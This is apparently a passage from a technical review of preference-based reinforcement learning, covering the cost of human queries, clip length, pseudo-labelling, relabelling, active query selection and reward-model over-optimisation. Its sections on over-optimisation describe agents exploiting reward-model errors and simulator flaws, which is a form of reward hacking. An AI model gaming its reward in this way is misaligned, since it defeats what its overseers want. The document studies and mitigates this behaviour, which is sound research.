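The extra 2,200 answers helped in only two of the six games. In Pong, the score was already close to the maximum of 21. In Enduro, exploration was the limiting factor. Ibarz and colleagues reached 1,400 in Enduro with 3,400 answers and no demonstrations, after switching to a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

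The footnote's conclusion depends on the prices it uses. Its estimate covers one successful run and leaves out recruitment, waiting and the five minutes each Atari contractor first spent playing the game. At the 750 answers an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, 5,000 answers would cost $48. More importantly, the estimate applies only if anyone can do the judging. If the task needed a specialist at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $500 against $25 of computing, and saving queries would again be well worth the effort.

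The conference version by Christiano and colleagues leaves out the footnote and the claim about diminishing returns. Leike and two of his coauthors on the paper wrote in the same year that the method would have to need fewer comparisons before it could work on real-world problems.

In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) argue that someone who answers thousands of questions will get tired and make more mistakes. They assume this effect without measuring it. They trained a second model to predict some of the answers, and reported that this reduced human inputs by up to 30% in experiments with a simulated teacher. At the footnote's prices, a 30% reduction would save about $11 out of $61.

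### Short clips and the cost of an answer

The dollar figures depend on how long each answer takes as well as on the number of queries. Akrour and colleagues had asked people about whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, with less than ten times as much human time. They also estimate that each comparison would have taken about ten times as long with whole trajectories.

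The amount of footage also grew less than the number of questions. In Wirth and colleagues' Acrobot experiment, the teacher made 16 comparisons of trajectories up to 500 steps long, for a total of up to 16,000 steps. The 700 comparisons on the robots used clips of 15 to 60 steps, for a total of 21,000 to 84,000 steps. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the number of questions alone clearly exaggerates the difference in effort.

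In early experiments, cutting clips below 1–2 seconds hardly reduced the time per answer, because a person needs a moment to understand any clip. For longer clips, answering time rose roughly linearly with length. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, so Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in this roughly linear range.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, analyse a related trade-off for a method that learns from clips without a reward model. Suppose a teacher can view $N$ steps in total, split into clips of $L$ steps. With high probability (at least $1-\delta$), the error in estimating how good the policy is stays below

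$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu.$$

Here $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. The first term grows with $L$ because longer clips mean fewer clips. The second term reflects the teacher's guess about what happens after the clip ends, which can be wrong by up to $\nu$. This term shrinks with $L$ because the guess matters less when the clip shows more. In the paper's simulated tests on Half-Cheetah, the best clip length rose as the viewing budget grew. The analysis counts only steps viewed and leaves out the moment a person needs to get oriented. Including that time would favour somewhat longer clips.

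The right clip length also depends on the task. The human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* used clips of up to 200 steps, because 50 steps were too few to judge the behaviour and much longer clips made reward learning harder.

Ranking methods by the number of queries can put them in the wrong order. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler problem, learning which words people consider positive. They timed real people answering three kinds of question, and used simulated annotators to find how many questions of each kind were needed for 75% accuracy. Multiplying the time per question by the number of questions gives the total time for each kind.

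| Question | Number needed | Seconds each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest questions, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore propose choosing questions by their expected information per second.

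Some work on training agents now reports how much human time it used. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) plots performance against minutes of feedback, because preferences take longer to give than the simpler labels it tests against them. After 20 minutes of feedback, the agents trained on preferences still performed considerably better than those trained on the simpler labels. In the user study for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each person spent 21 minutes with each of two interfaces, one for comparing groups of behaviours and one for comparing pairs. Comparing groups led to a better policy in seven of ten sessions.

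Comparing methods by human time still requires a fair baseline. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) had people rank whole clusters of similar states on a map of the state space. In experiments with mostly simulated people, they report reaching the baseline's best performance 2.5 times faster on one robot task and 7 times faster on another. Their baseline compared single states at 3 seconds per answer. Christiano and colleagues had already found single frames much less useful than clips, which take barely longer to judge. The advantage over comparing clips, the method people actually use, is therefore probably smaller.

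## How can unlabelled simulation replace human answers, and when does that fail?

A simulator produces far more behaviour than a person can judge. In the 2017 Atari experiments, people saw about half a percent of it, and the learning algorithm used the rest once and then discarded it. Most of the methods below need fewer queries because they learn more from behaviour that nobody has judged.

### Exploring before the first question

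An untrained agent moves at random. A simulated four-legged robot, for example, twitches on the ground, and a person comparing two clips of it has little basis for preferring one.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore for 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, before asking anything. During this phase it earns a reward for novelty alone,

$$r^{\text{int}}(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert,$$

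where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those already visited. States far from anything seen before score highest, so the agent learns to get into many different positions. The first questions then show behaviours that actually differ.

This assumes that distance between states reflects differences a person would care about, and that trying unusual actions does no harm. The second assumption is safe in a simulator, but rewarding a physical robot for reaching new positions can easily damage something.

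### Relabelling stored experience

Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's rollouts, because these work better when the reward keeps changing. Off-policy algorithms reuse old steps from a replay buffer, so they need much less new experience. However, each step is stored with the reward that the reward model predicted at the time, and these rewards go out of date when the model changes.

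Lee and colleagues' fix in PEBBLE is to recompute the reward of every stored step after each update of the reward model. Wirth and colleagues had done the same in 2016 with their weighted features, and PEBBLE made it work with neural networks.

Suppose the buffer holds 200,000 steps of a walking robot, and the person has given 100 answers. The reward model has learned only that speed is good, so the reward equals the speed. In the next 50 answers, the person keeps preferring clips in which the robot is upright. After refitting, the reward is 0.5 × speed + 2 × torso height. The rewards for three of the stored steps change as follows.

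| Stored step | Speed | Torso height | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawling fast | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Walking | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Standing still | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Crawling drops from best to worst. The program applies the new formula to the other 199,997 steps, then re-estimates the value of each action from the same stored transitions. The policy shifts from crawling towards walking before the robot takes another step or the person answers another question.

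If each clip lasts 50 steps, the 150 answers covered at most 15,000 steps, or 7.5% of the buffer, yet they determined the rewards for the whole buffer. Without relabelling, 95% of the buffer would still have the old rewards after another 10,000 steps, and the agent would keep learning to crawl.

Relabelling works because new answers change only the score. If a push tipped the robot over, that stays true whatever the person turns out to want. But relabelling cannot supply experience that the buffer lacks, so a robot that has never taken a step upright cannot learn how from rescored data.

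On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE matched agents trained on the true reward, using 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher. A reimplementation of the 2017 method fell short of its counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. On the four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further.

Robot-arm tasks were much harder and took between 2,500 and 50,000 answers. At 4 seconds each, 50,000 answers would take a person 56 hours. Lee and colleagues also gave some answers themselves. They taught Hopper to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in 2017, though the evidence is again a video.

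### Letting the program label its own clips

PEBBLE still fits its reward model only to pairs that a person has compared. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds pairs that nobody has compared. For each of these, the current reward model predicts which clip the person would prefer. If it gives that clip a probability above 0.99 (0.999 on some tasks), SURF uses that prediction, called a pseudo-label, in place of a person's answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6 points between the two clips' total rewards.

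A pseudo-label pushes the model towards confident predictions on behaviour the person never saw. This helps if those predictions are mostly right, but the pseudo-label adds no new information about what the person wants.

SURF also uses cropping to get many slightly different training examples from each human answer. It cuts both clips of a judged pair to a random shorter window and keeps the original answer as the label. This assumes that the preference still holds for the shortened clips. If the person rejected a clip because the robot fell over in the last few steps, a crop that removes the fall may make the label wrong.

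On Window Open, a simulated robot-arm task, SURF with 400 answers matched agents trained on the true reward. Park and colleagues compare this with 2,500 answers for PEBBLE, about six times as many. PEBBLE with 400 answers was far behind, but it may need fewer than 2,500, because Park and colleagues took that number from the earlier paper and did not search for the smallest number that would work. On a walking task, SURF helped most when there were only 50 or 100 answers.

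With even fewer answers, pseudo-labels can make performance worse. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave several methods ten answers each, along with a fixed set of recorded behaviour. On one Hopper dataset, an agent trained on the ten answers alone scored 36.5, and adding SURF's pseudo-labels reduced this to 9.3. The likely cause is confirmation bias, in which the model's early mistakes become labels and training on those labels makes it more certain of the mistakes.

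Their method, VOTP, avoids this loop because its pseudo-labels do not come from the reward model. A video model trained on clips of everyday human activity converts each robot clip into a list of numbers. VOTP then matches unjudged clips to judged ones, choosing the weights that minimize the total weighted distance between them.

Suppose the person preferred clip A to clip B, and the program has to label the unjudged clips X and Y. X matches A with weight 0.4 and B with weight 0.1, while Y matches A with weight 0.1 and B with weight 0.4. The evidence that X is better is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15, out of a maximum of 0.25. With more judged pairs, the program adds up the evidence from all of them and keeps only the stronger results.

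The table gives average scores for locomotion and average success rates (in percent) for robot-arm tasks, with four datasets in each group. There were about 10,000 extra pairs for locomotion and 50,000 for the robot-arm tasks.

| What the reward model learned from | Locomotion | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 answers | 65.3 | 31.0 |
| 10 answers and SURF's pseudo-labels | 59.5 | 51.0 |
| 10 answers and VOTP's pseudo-labels | 92.8 | 67.6 |
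| Simulated teacher's labels for all pairs | 92.4 | 80.1 |

On locomotion tasks, ten answers with pseudo-labels worked as well as thousands of answers without them. But Luu and colleagues also found that 50 to 100 answers were enough without pseudo-labels, and going from 100 answers to ten saves a person only about six minutes. On the arm tasks, the method without pseudo-labels needed around 1,000 answers, so the possible saving is about an hour, although ten answers with pseudo-labels did not fully match the results from more answers.

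### Giving the reward model a head start

A new reward model starts with random weights, so people spend some of their effort teaching it obvious things. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, collected 50,000 steps from a random policy and labelled every one with the lowest possible reward. They trained the reward model on these labels before asking any questions. The agent then trained briefly so that the first questions would show more than random behaviour.

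Some of the labels are wrong, since a random policy occasionally does something useful. Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting bias was small. They added the step to four existing methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, on nine simulated tasks. With the same number of answers, it significantly improved learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task and did not significantly hurt it in any. They also report success in a study with 16 people. The step should help less on tasks where random behavior is already fairly good.

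Training on related tasks can also reduce the number of labels a new task needs. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes a method by Hejna and Sadigh that trains a reward model on many earlier tasks so that it can adapt to a new one with only a few preference labels. That count excludes the data for the earlier tasks, which someone has to supply. The method also helps only if the new task resembles the earlier ones.

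Knowledge of the dynamics can also help, even without any earlier task. According to *UBP2*, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022) used previously collected transitions to build the environment's dynamics into reward learning. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further. Their program learns which states tend to follow from each action, using recorded behaviour without rewards, and summarises each state as a vector $b(s)$ of at most a few hundred numbers. States that play a similar part in what happens next should get similar vectors.

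Learning the person's preferences then means finding one direction $z$ that points towards preferred clips and away from rejected ones. If $b^+$ and $b^-$ are the average vectors of the two clips, the loss for each answer is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z^\top b^+}}{e^{z^\top b^+}+e^{z^\top b^-}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with one unknown for each number in the vector instead of a neural network. Yang and colleagues say the method has no reward model, although $z$ amounts to a linear one. A second stage also adjusts the vectors.

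With 2,000 answers from a simulated teacher, the method averaged 847 points out of 1,000 on four tasks with a four-legged robot, compared with 631 for the best competing preference method. In a similar test on the same tasks, cutting the answers from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

However, the recorded behaviour has to cover the places the task requires reaching. On a task where a point moves to one corner of a square, the method scored 927 when the target was the top-left corner and 6 when it was the bottom-right. The recordings contained few visits to the bottom-right corner, and more answers about the other places would not have helped much.

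### Practising inside a learned model

A learned model of the dynamics can add imaginary steps to the real ones that relabelling reuses. The program in *UBP2* starts with no recorded behaviour and learns the dynamics, the reward and the long-term value of actions as it goes. It keeps an ensemble of models for each of the three and treats disagreement within an ensemble as uncertainty.

Before each real step, the program tries out 512 action sequences in its learned model, usually seven steps long, and improves them over six rounds. That makes about 21,500 imaginary steps for one real step. It scores each sequence by

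$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\hat r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right)+\gamma^H\left(\hat q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right).$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $\hat q_H$ is the predicted value of everything after the last planned step, and each $\sigma$ is the uncertainty in the reward, dynamics or value. The $\lambda$ terms are positive, so the plan gets a bonus for going where the models' predictions are uncertain. The program carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again, which keeps prediction errors from building up over a long run.

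The tests covered ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 to 10,000 answers from a simulated teacher and a million real steps. The success rate, averaged across tasks and over the whole of training, was 76%. A version without the bonuses or the method's rule for choosing questions reached 63%, and two methods without a dynamics model reached about 61%. The success rate varied widely between tasks. On Hammer, it was only 30%, even with 10,000 answers.

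These results are stronger evidence of faster learning per environment step than of fewer queries, because the main comparison used standard query budgets. Removing the bonus for uncertain dynamics lowered the average to 70%, but removing the bonus for uncertain reward lowered it by less than one percentage point. At least on these tasks, the bonuses seem to have helped mostly with learning how the arm and the objects move.

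### Practice finds the reward model's mistakes

All these methods train a policy for a long time against a reward estimate based on few answers. The estimate has errors, and the longer the agent trains, the more likely it is to find them.

Searching through more behaviours finds larger errors in the reward model. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the model's errors are random with a standard deviation of 1 point. The behaviour with the highest predicted reward will on average look 3.2 points better than it is. With only ten behaviours, it would look 1.5 points better.

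Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score while the true reward stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model nearly always raises that model's score, but improves the true reward only up to a point.

Measuring this with people would take a huge number of answers, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to judge language-model responses. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised responses against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

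One way to optimise is to draw $n$ responses and keep the one with the highest predicted reward. In that case the true improvement closely followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the true reward rises until $d=2.5$, where the gain is 1.25. At $d=5$ the gain is back to zero, and after that the policy is worse than when it started.

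Gao and colleagues show that selecting on normally distributed noise only slows the improvement in true reward, so random errors like those in the example above cannot explain the fall. The reward models must also have errors of another kind, for instance larger ones for the unusual responses that heavy optimisation finds.

Gao and colleagues found that more answers reduced over-optimisation and raised the best true reward, but they found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many answers helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same answers made no difference. The threshold is not universal, since simulated robots have learned from 50 answers.

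Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for the number of answers. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons, when the policy may move at most $K$ from its starting point (again measured by KL), is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward response among those compared, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

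If $p$ is 1, the ceiling is 3.3 standard deviations with 100 comparisons and 4.5 with 10,000, so a hundred times as many answers raise it by 37%. A designer can also use the formula to decide when to stop moving the policy. The useful limit on $K$ is about 5.3 with 100 comparisons and 9.9 with 10,000, and going further only risks exploiting errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97–99% of the variation. But the exact ceiling should not carry over to robots, because in the theoretical model the rewards of different responses are independent, so an answer about one response gives no information about a similar one. Cropping, matching clips and learned dynamics all save queries by relying on such similarities.

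Evidence from robot control is more limited. Yang and colleagues fitted an ordinary reward model to preferences on two walking tasks and used it to choose the agent's behaviour. The results were much worse than with the true reward, and the predicted rewards clustered in the middle of the range. Yang and colleagues call this over-optimisation, but it shows only that the reward model was poor. An experiment would have to vary the amount of practice to show that practice made the results worse.

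### Fresh answers, penalties and limits

The most direct remedy is to keep asking the person questions during training, as in the 2017 method. The person can then reject clips that exploit a mistake, and the next update can correct it.

Once the questions run out, the agent keeps practising in simulation against a reward model that no one corrects. On the easiest task in *UBP2*, closing a door, the published settings use up all 500 answers in roughly the first 100,000 steps, leaving 900,000 steps of practice without corrections. The success rate was still 98%, so a frozen reward model can be good enough when the task is simple.

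Another remedy is to penalise uncertainty by subtracting the standard deviation of several reward models' scores from their average. Suppose three models score one behaviour 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. The second behaviour has the higher average, 6 against 5, but the penalty reduces it to 2.4 and leaves the first at 5. Training then favours the behaviour on which the models agree. This protects against mistakes only where the models disagree, and models trained on the same few answers can share a mistake.

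Whether to add a bonus or a penalty for uncertainty depends on whether the person can still answer questions. During learning, a bonus leads the agent to try uncertain behaviour, where new answers can correct the models. A penalty seems more sensible once the questions run out, though it lowered success rates in the only test of this in *UBP2*. Switching from a bonus to a penalty at test time cut the success rate from 86% to 51% on one task, from 78% to 31% on another and from 36% to 6% on a third. On a fourth, it fell by less than 4 points. The penalty also applied to uncertainty in the dynamics and value models, so the test doesn't show whether penalising uncertain rewards alone would have helped.

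Designers can also limit how far the policy moves. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues tried penalizing the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, and it did not improve the true reward at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Designers still need to choose a good stopping point, and Aouad and colleagues offer a formula for doing so.

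Wirth and colleagues used a different bound in 2016, which limits the distance from the previous policy. Many small steps can still take the policy far from where it started. A limit on total distance suits a language model, which already writes decent responses before this training begins, but a robot that starts with random movements has to change its behaviour a lot to be useful. When learning from recordings, a designer can instead keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, if some of it was good.

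### From simulator to robot

Asking more preference queries does not stop a policy from exploiting flaws in its simulator. If the simulator gets friction slightly wrong, the person answering can see a clip in which a robot's grip holds when it would slip in reality. Their answers show what they want the robot to do, but testing whether it will do so requires physical trials.

The visual part of the gap may be easier to handle. In simulation, Luu and colleagues changed the lighting, textures and backgrounds of the unjudged clips, but not the physics, and left the judged clips alone. Average success on two tasks stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% without the changes.

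They also tested VOTP on a physical Sawyer robot arm, without a simulator. For each of two tasks, someone steered the arm by keyboard through 50 demonstrations, half of which succeeded. A person then compared a few pairs of clips from these recordings, and the program added pseudo-labels for thousands more pairs. The policy learned entirely from the recordings.

| | Lift Banana | Drawer Open |
|---|---|---|
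| Demonstrations | 50 | 50 |
| Human answers | 5 | 10 |
| Unjudged pairs | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Success when copying all demonstrations | 20% | 40% |
| Success with human answers only | 50% | 50% |
| Success with VOTP's pseudo-labels | 80% | 70% |

Each success rate comes from only ten attempts. With pseudo-labels, there were three more successes on one task and two more on the other, which could easily be luck. A failed attempt at lifting the banana is clearer evidence that the pseudo-labels helped. The reward model trained on five answers gave high rewards to part of that attempt, and the one trained with pseudo-labels did not.

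At the invented prices used earlier, and assuming each demonstration takes a minute of attended robot time, the 50 demonstrations for Lift Banana cost $25 and the five answers cost 17 cents. Having a person judge all 2,000 pairs would have cost another $67, so the pseudo-labels could be worthwhile. But once only five answers are needed, only the cost of demonstrations is still worth reducing.

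## How should the next question be chosen?

A set of 1,000 recorded clips contains 499,500 possible pairs, of which a person might judge a few hundred. Active query selection means choosing the pairs whose answers should improve the reward model most. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, selection sometimes did worse than picking pairs at random, so a designer has to consider whether to use a selection rule at all, as well as which one.

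### Three ways to score a pair

The common rules start from several reward models that all fit the answers so far. These can be an ensemble, or random draws from a probability distribution over reward models. For a candidate pair, model $m$ gives a probability $p_m$ that the person prefers clip 1, and the $M$ models together give an average $\bar p$. The rules also use the entropy of a two-way answer,

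$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. The program shows the person the pair with the highest score on one of these measures:

$$\text{predictive entropy}=h(\bar p),$$

$$\text{ensemble disagreement}=\frac1M\sum_m(p_m-\bar p)^2,$$

$$\text{expected information gain}=h(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m h(p_m).$$

Information gain is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew which reward model was right. Some uncertainty would remain because the person's choice is partly random.

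Suppose there are three equally plausible reward models and two candidate pairs of clips. In the look-alike pair, the clips are nearly identical, and all three models predict a 0.5 probability that a person will prefer the first. In the disputed pair, the first clip shows a fast crawl and the second shows a slow walk, and the models predict 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95.

| | Look-alike pair | Disputed pair |
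|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0 | 0.135 |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.48 bits |

Predictive entropy gives both pairs the same score because it uses only the models' average prediction. Disagreement and information gain both score the disputed pair higher. If the person picks the crawl, the probability of being right falls from 33% to 3% for the model that predicted 0.05 and rises from 33% to 63% for the model that predicted 0.95. An answer about the look-alike pair would leave all three models at 33%.

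Disagreement and information gain can also differ. Predictions of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.40 have about the same variance as predictions of 0.275, 0.5 and 0.725, but the information gain is 0.21 bits for the first set and 0.10 for the second. In the first set, two of the models almost rule out one answer, so receiving that answer would nearly eliminate both of them. Predictive entropy has the practical advantage of working with a single reward model, while the other two scores would be zero for every pair.

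### Easy questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed replacing volume removal, a popular rule in robotics, with information gain. Volume removal favours questions whose answers should rule out as many reward weights as possible. For two options, its score is $1-\bar p^2-(1-\bar p)^2$, which again depends only on the average prediction. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. They concluded that volume removal works in practice because the search usually gets stuck before it finds this useless question.

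In one example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's favourite. With volume removal, the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. In theory, the answer halves the range, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds. If the person prefers whichever speed is closer to the ideal, a choice between 3 and 7 splits the range at the same point and is much easier to answer. Information gain favours such questions because a larger gap in reward makes the person's choice more reliable.

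In a user study, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer. A later study by some of the same researchers, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), gave each participant 15 questions chosen by each rule in a driving simulator, a ball-tossing task and a physical robot task. Information gain led to faster learning in all three.

Both rules choose each question without planning later ones, because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. Ignoring sampling errors, Bıyık and colleagues proved that the information gain rule obtains at least 95% as much information as the best sequence when it asks about three times as many questions.

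Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The program subtracts a penalty from each question's expected information gain and stops when every remaining question scores below zero. If the penalty is 0.1 bits, the disputed pair is worth asking about but the look-alike pair is not. The penalty can be higher for questions that take longer to answer. But someone still has to decide how many bits justify a minute of a person's time, and some bits are of little use because they concern parts of the reward that hardly affect what the robot does.

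### Asking only what would change the behaviour

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, address this problem directly. Their program learns the weights of a cost function, where lower is better. Let $P$ be the best path under weights $w_P$, let $c(P,w_Q)$ be the cost of that path under other weights $w_Q$, and let $c^*(w_Q)$ be the lowest cost that any path can achieve under $w_Q$. The regret is

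$$r(w_P,w_Q)=\frac{c(P,w_Q)}{c^*(w_Q)}.$$

If the robot takes a path with a cost of 15 to the person when the best path has a cost of 10, the regret is 15/10, or 1.5. This regret measures the loss from ending up with a wrong estimate of what the person wants, unlike cumulative regret, which counts losses during learning.

The program looks for two sets of weights that are both plausible and would lead to costly mistakes if the program confused them. It maximises

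$$\Pr(w_P\mid\text{answers})\,\Pr(w_Q\mid\text{answers})\,\big[r(w_P,w_Q)+r(w_Q,w_P)\big],$$

and then shows the person the best path under each. If two sets of weights lead to the same path, the regret is 1 in both directions, the lowest possible value. The program has no reason to tell them apart, whereas information gain may spend several questions on doing so.

Wilde and colleagues compared the maximum-regret rule with information gain by asking simulated users ten questions, and repeated each driving test 200 times. With four features, the rules did about equally well. With more features, the maximum-regret rule brought three quarters of the runs close to the best driving after eight questions, while the median error with information gain was still about 0.05 after ten. For a mobile robot with 19 unknown weights, the maximum-regret rule found the best path in nearly every run after five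 questions. With information gain, the path's cost was still about 15% too high on average after eight. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with the maximum-regret rule, because paths with high regret differ a lot in cost. In the four-feature driving test, they answered correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% for information gain.

However, the program has to find the best behaviour for every set of weights it considers. The driving tests used 200 sets, which is manageable when a planner can find a path quickly. In deep reinforcement learning, finding the best behaviour for one reward function takes a full training run. Christiano and colleagues paid $25 per Atari run. At that price, 200 runs would cost $5,000, far more than the $36 of human answers the runs were meant to save.

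### What it costs to find a good question

Choosing questions by information gain usually also requires a large supply of candidate pairs of trajectories. Methods such as PEBBLE take these from the replay buffer, which training fills anyway, but a program that searches more widely has to simulate extra trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, sampled 500,000 pairs. A physical robot could supply about that many by running 1,000 one-minute trials and pairing each with every other, but the trials would take 17 hours. Bıyık and Sadigh say that their method is easy to use where a simulator exists, and that safety-critical systems need more research to keep the search from trying unsafe actions.

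Searching for the next question takes time, even in a simulator. Bıyık and Sadigh measured how long a program took to produce each question when it used volume removal and updated its estimate after every answer, and compared this with choosing ten questions at once.

| Task | One at a time (seconds per question) | Batches of ten (seconds per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
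| Mountain Car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Tosser | 149.3 | 3.9 |

If a person takes 4 seconds to answer, each question in Driver takes 83 seconds in total when the program chooses questions one at a time, and 9.5 seconds when it chooses them in batches. With batches, the person can answer almost nine times as many questions in the same time. The comparison somewhat favors the batch method, because Bıyık and Sadigh sampled its candidates in advance.

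A batch wastes questions if it contains ten versions of the same one. The program should therefore maximise the joint entropy of all $b$ answers,

$$\max\ H(y_1,y_2,\dots,y_b),$$

given what it currently believes about the weights. If the answer to one question nearly settles another, including both adds little to the joint entropy. The number of possible batches is far too large to search, so Bıyık and Sadigh tried four shortcuts. In the most successful, successive elimination, the program starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs, finds the two most similar, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

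On a simple artificial task, choosing questions one at a time needed the fewest answers. Successive elimination, a batch method, came second, followed by the other batch methods and then random choice. On Lunar Lander and Tosser, choosing one at a time did poorly, probably because the search got stuck on bad questions. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also choose questions in batches, using a statistical criterion with theoretical guarantees.

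### Pairs that people can judge

In the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison is hard only when the two rewards are close. People can also have trouble when the robot hardly moves in either clip, or when the clips show the same movement with small variations.

Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, look at the movement itself. For each pair of robot-arm clips, their program calculates a motion score and a direction score,

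$$m=\frac{1}{\sum_{x\in\text{clip 1}}f_1(x)+\sum_{x\in\text{clip 2}}f_2(x)},\qquad d=v_1\cdot v_2.$$

Here $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$ estimate how tightly the gripper's positions in each clip cluster around $x$, so $m$ is low when the gripper stays in one place. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the main directions of movement. The program keeps the 30% of sampled pairs with the highest $m$, and from these it shows the pairs with the lowest $d$. One weakness is that principal component analysis, which finds the main directions, doesn't determine which way along each line is forward. Unless the program fixes the sign, two clips of the same movement could score $-1$, as if they were opposites.

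Ni and colleagues added SENIOR to PEBBLE and tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks. After a million steps, the average success rate was 86%, compared with 53% for PEBBLE alone. A version built on a stronger method reached 97%. On Door Lock, that version succeeded almost every time with 250 answers, while competing methods needed 1,000 or more. SENIOR also changes how the agent explores, but its rule for selecting questions helped even without that change.

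These results do not show that easier questions were the reason. The simulated teacher always chose the clip with the higher true reward, however alike the clips looked, so no question was hard for it. SENIOR selects clips with more movement, and the reward model may have learned more from them for that reason alone. The argument for easy questions depends on a separate test, in which Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong and the success rate fell sharply. If confusing pairs cause people to make that many mistakes, avoiding those pairs should help.

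Clips can also be too different. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, treat every option as a point in space and the person's ideal as another point, $w$. If $D_p$ and $D_q$ are the squared distances from $w$ to options $p$ and $q$, the probability that the person prefers $p$ is

$$\Pr(p\succ q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=\frac{D_q-D_p}{\sigma_0\sqrt{D_q^2+D_p^2}}.$$

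The square root makes answers less reliable when both options are far from the ideal. With $\sigma_0=0.3$, a person picks the closer option 92% of the time if the distances are 1 and 2, but only 60% of the time if they are 11 and 12. Under a model that used only the difference $D_q-D_p$, the distant pair would be easier to judge.

Given this model, the program can construct a question instead of searching for one. It places the two options a moderate distance apart, on opposite sides of its best estimate of the ideal, along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. In the plate example, it might offer 3 and 7 metres per second. If only a fixed set of options exists, the program looks for a pair close to the constructed one.

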